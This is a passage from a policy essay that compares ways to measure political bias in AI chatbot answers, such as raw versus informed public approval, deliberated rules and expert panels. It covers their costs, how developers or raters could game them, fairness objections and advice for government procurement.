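A company that sells to the American government doesn't have to use any of the five, because the documents that agencies must request need not include a bias test. If an agency does ask for one, the company could submit results from any of them. But raw approval alone would be weak evidence of truth-seeking, which OMB defines partly as prioritising accuracy and scientific inquiry, because the bland answer wins approval by leaving out evidence that one side dislikes. Informed approval or an expert panel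 would give the agency better evidence. The advantage of deliberated rules is that a company can publish them and let officials check answers against them.

### What they would cost

PARETO paid its 7,434 raters at most $3 each, or no more than about $22,300 in total and $14 for each of its 1,600 answers. The survey took about twelve minutes, so raters earned up to about 25 cents a minute. At that rate, having every rater also read a ten-minute briefing on each of their four issues would add $10 per person and raise the total to about $97,000. Measuring both kinds of approval with separate groups of the same size would cost about $119,000, plus the work of writing 20 briefings. Resnick and colleagues paid raters twice as much for a rating with research as for one without, which suggests a smaller increase, but those raters judged single articles and prepared no more than a few links.

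Deliberation is expensive upfront but costs little afterwards. At PARETO's rate, paying 500 people for ten hours of discussion would cost $75,000, excluding experts' fees, but the resulting rules could cover every issue for years. The fourth design still needs raw ratings for each new set of answers.

Expert time costs the most per answer. If ten experts each spent five minutes on every PARETO answer, they would need more than 1,300 hours, or about $267,000 at $200 an hour. Forum AI's plan avoids most of this expense by having experts judge some answers and a model imitate their judgments on the rest.

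These sums are small for a leading AI company but not for a start-up. They also recur, because each new model gives different answers, so even a rich company will probably use model judges for routine testing. It could make these judges more credible by having people on both sides rate a sample of the answers and checking whether the judges predict those ratings.

### How people could game them

Developers can raise raw approval by polishing the tone of an answer, since PARETO's raters praised tone far more often than accuracy. They can raise informed approval by slanting the briefing. Publishing both scores makes either trick easier to spot, though a developer could still hide the gap between them by using a briefing from which people learn nothing. An expert panel is small, so a company has fewer people to hand-pick or influence. If experts train a model judge and the company can query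 it freely, the company can train its chatbot to score well with that judge.

Raters can also cheat by giving insincere ratings. Suppose 12 percent of opponents give the bland answer a zero, whatever they think of it. If they would otherwise have rated it like the rest of their side, opponents' average drops from 0.68 to about 0.60, and the gap between the sides grows from 0.01 to just over 0.09. An answer that leans slightly against the raise, rated 0.72 by opponents and 0.63 by supporters, would then win with a gap of 0.09. The same tactic works on informed approval, because briefed raters can be insincere too.

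PARETO's raters had no reason to do this, because they were paid strangers who did not know which model had written the answers, and nothing depended on their scores. If a federal contract depended on the scores, advocacy groups might encourage their members to join the rating panels. Drawing raters at random from the population and keeping the purpose of the survey vague would make such a campaign harder.

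### Who could fairly complain

Under raw approval, people whose best evidence is missing from an answer could complain that nobody told the raters about it. Under informed approval, people who never read the briefing could complain that briefed people chose an answer for them that they dislike, though this complaint is weaker if the developer is open about using briefed raters. Publishing both scores partly answers both complaints, but it also gives each side a number to quote when it dislikes the result.

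People who didn't take part in a deliberation may object to the rules it produces, and so may participants who liked a rule until they saw its effects. Someone might support sourced estimates in general, then find that on the minimum wage the rule leads to an answer that is full of figures but doesn't mention the dignity of work.

Expert panels have a harder problem with representation. Suppose 90 percent of specialists on some issue favour one side, while the public is evenly split. A panel with equal numbers from each side gives the dissenting 10 percent of specialists half the votes, and the majority can object that this misrepresents the state of knowledge. A panel that mirrors the profession gives the side that half the public supports only a tenth of the seats. The majority of specialists have the better complaint if the specialists disagree about facts. If they disagree about values,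 the underrepresented half of the public has the better complaint, because expertise in economics doesn't make someone an authority on how much an employer's freedom is worth.

### What a large gap would tell a developer

A large difference between raw and informed approval is a reason to reread the answer. When approval falls after a briefing, raters have probably learned about something the answer left out or got wrong. The bland answer lost approval on both sides this way. The developer should ask raters what they found missing and add it.

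When approval rises after readers are briefed, the content is probably sound, but uninformed readers have no reason to believe it. The developer should keep the evidence and explain it better. If approval changes on only one side, the answer may have omitted something that matters mainly to that side, or the briefing may have been slanted. Repeating the test with a briefing written by people on that side would help show which.

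A small difference is harder to interpret. Raters may have skimmed the briefing, which a quiz would reveal, or the briefing may have raised some ratings and lowered others. If half the opponents rated an answer 0.20 higher after the briefing and half rated it 0.20 lower, the average would not change. The developer should therefore also compare how spread out the ratings are.

Developers should not train a chatbot to reduce the difference between informed and uninformed approval, because the easiest way to do that would be to write answers so vague that no briefing could change anyone's opinion of them.

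### Setting a default and buying a chatbot

Measuring both kinds of approval is the best of the five designs for developers, provided they decide in advance how to combine them. A reasonable rule would require an answer to score at least 0.60 with each side before a briefing, then choose among the remaining answers by informed approval. That minimum is realistic because PARETO found an answer that exceeded it on every issue. In the minimum wage example, the original informative answer fails because it scores only 0.52 with opponents, while the rewritten one passes and is chosen. The drawback of requiring some trust from people who haven't read a briefing is that the bland answer would remain the default until someone wrote the new version.

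In this scheme, experts from both sides would be more useful for correcting the briefing and the facts in the answer than for casting the deciding vote. Developers could limit the full test to issues where a small trial shows that a briefing changes the ratings, and use uninformed approval for the rest.

Governments should be more cautious. Hall argues that a government can set ground rules but should not rule on particular AI answers, because that leads towards the state control of information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. A required approval score would come close to this, even if the public supplied the ratings, because officials would have to choose the issues, the sides and the briefing. It would also burden small companies most and give partisans a reason to rate dishonestly.

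An agency that buys a chatbot for public use could instead ask the vendor to publish both sets of ratings, along with the briefing and the survey questions. OMB's memo already lets agencies request bias test results, so this would need no new law. To answer Hickok's objection to self-evaluation, the agency could have an independent survey organisation recruit the raters and choose which of the chatbot's answers they see.
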